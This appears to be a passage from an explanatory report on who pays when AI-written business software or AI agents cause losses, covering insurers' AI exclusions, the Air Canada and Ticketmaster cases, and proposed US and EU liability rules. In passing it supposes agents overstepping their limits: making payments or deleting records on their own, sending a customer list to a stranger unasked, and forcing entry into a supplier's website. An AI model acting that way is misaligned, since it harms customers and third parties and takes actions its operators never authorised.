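Insurance policies often cover payments to fraudsters in a separate section with a much lower limit. Insurers may also refuse to pay unless someone phoned the supplier to confirm the change of account number. The policy may not cover paying a supplier twice by mistake.

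Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard AI exclusions to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for insurers, published three versions. The broadest excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation and copyright infringement in advertising, and the third is for policies that insure products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies.

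It is unclear how these exclusions apply to an ordinary program that an AI wrote months earlier. An insurer could argue that a flooded living room arose from generative AI because an agent wrote the faulty calculation. The contractor could reply that no AI was running when the boiler failed. Nobody seems to have tested this in court, so the owner should ask his broker four questions and get the answers in writing:

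- Does any of our policies exclude losses from AI, and does that include software an AI wrote?
- Are we covered if an AI agent makes a payment or deletes records by itself?
- What do we have to do before paying a new or changed account number?
- Are we covered if we sell or give our software to another firm?

The heating contractor's existing insurance probably would not cover the software it sells, because the insurer set the premium without expecting the business to supply software. The contractor would need a separate professional liability policy, and the premium could easily exceed the income from a few sales.

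### Court rulings and fines so far

No court or regulator seems to have published a decision on who pays for a flaw in AI-written business software. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few American precedents for harm by AI agents in general. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that the legal responsibility of AI companies and their users "remains unsettled".

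Two decisions about chatbots went against the businesses that used them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. In 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million after attackers stole card details through a third-party chatbot on its payment page. Neither case involved AI-written code, but the contractor's owner would be unwise to rely on blaming the agent.

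### Proposals to shift the loss to AI developers

The case for making AI developers pay more is that they are better able than the contractor to prevent mistakes. The contractor's office manager can't read the code, while the developer can test its agent on thousands of tasks and correct a common mistake for every customer at once. A liability cap of $600 gives the developer little financial reason to do so, although the developer also has a reputation to protect.

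A developer could also spread the cost across its customers. Suppose an agent's mistakes cause a $50,000 leak at one in 1,000 small firms each year. A firm that had to pay for its own leak might close, but the developer could cover all the leaks by charging each firm about $50 more a year. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It says this only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

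The usual objection to strict liability is that it would hold back innovation. If one in 50 firms suffered the $50,000 leak each year, the developer would have to charge each firm an extra $1,000 a year to cover the losses, and it might instead stop serving small firms or ban customer records. Lovable already bans some sensitive data on its standard plans. Another objection is that the developer doesn't control how people use the agent. It can't know that the office manager ignored a warning, skipped the row count or gave the agent her own login. A firm that never had to pay would also have less reason to be careful.

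A reasonable compromise would make each side pay for losses caused by what it controls. The developer would be liable for unsafe default settings and faults in its platform, and the firm for the data it chose to store and the warnings it ignored. Of the American bills, the AI LEAD Act probably comes closest. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and it would treat businesses that substantially modify or deliberately misuse an AI system as developers. It would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm that an AI system causes, which could weaken the 12-month caps. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also proposes banning liability waivers, but only for developers of the most advanced models.

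Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. The sponsors promise civil penalties for developers that break the rules and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

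On that description, the bill would help the contractor's customers more than the contractor. If an agent sent the customer list to a stranger without being asked, the households would be third parties and could probably claim from the developer. It is less clear that they could claim if the office manager chose to publish an app that lacked an access check, because the model would not have acted against anyone. The contractor is the developer's customer, so the cap might still apply to its own financial losses. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

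Other proposals would make it easier to sue developers, or would increase the risk for firms that use agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would help third parties sue developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. The contractor could count as an operator if its agent forced its way into a supplier's website to look up prices. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would also impose a duty of care on businesses that deploy AI (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

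The RISE Act would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they published details of how their models work and fail, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Professionals who use AI would remain liable to their clients. If an accountant relied on a faulty AI-written tool, the client could then have no one else to sue.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether existing law covers AI agents that act on their own.

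The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member who supports them compared AI to ordinary goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works well for an agent that deletes a customer's files by itself, but less well for the invoice app, because the office manager helped design the app and decided when to put it online.
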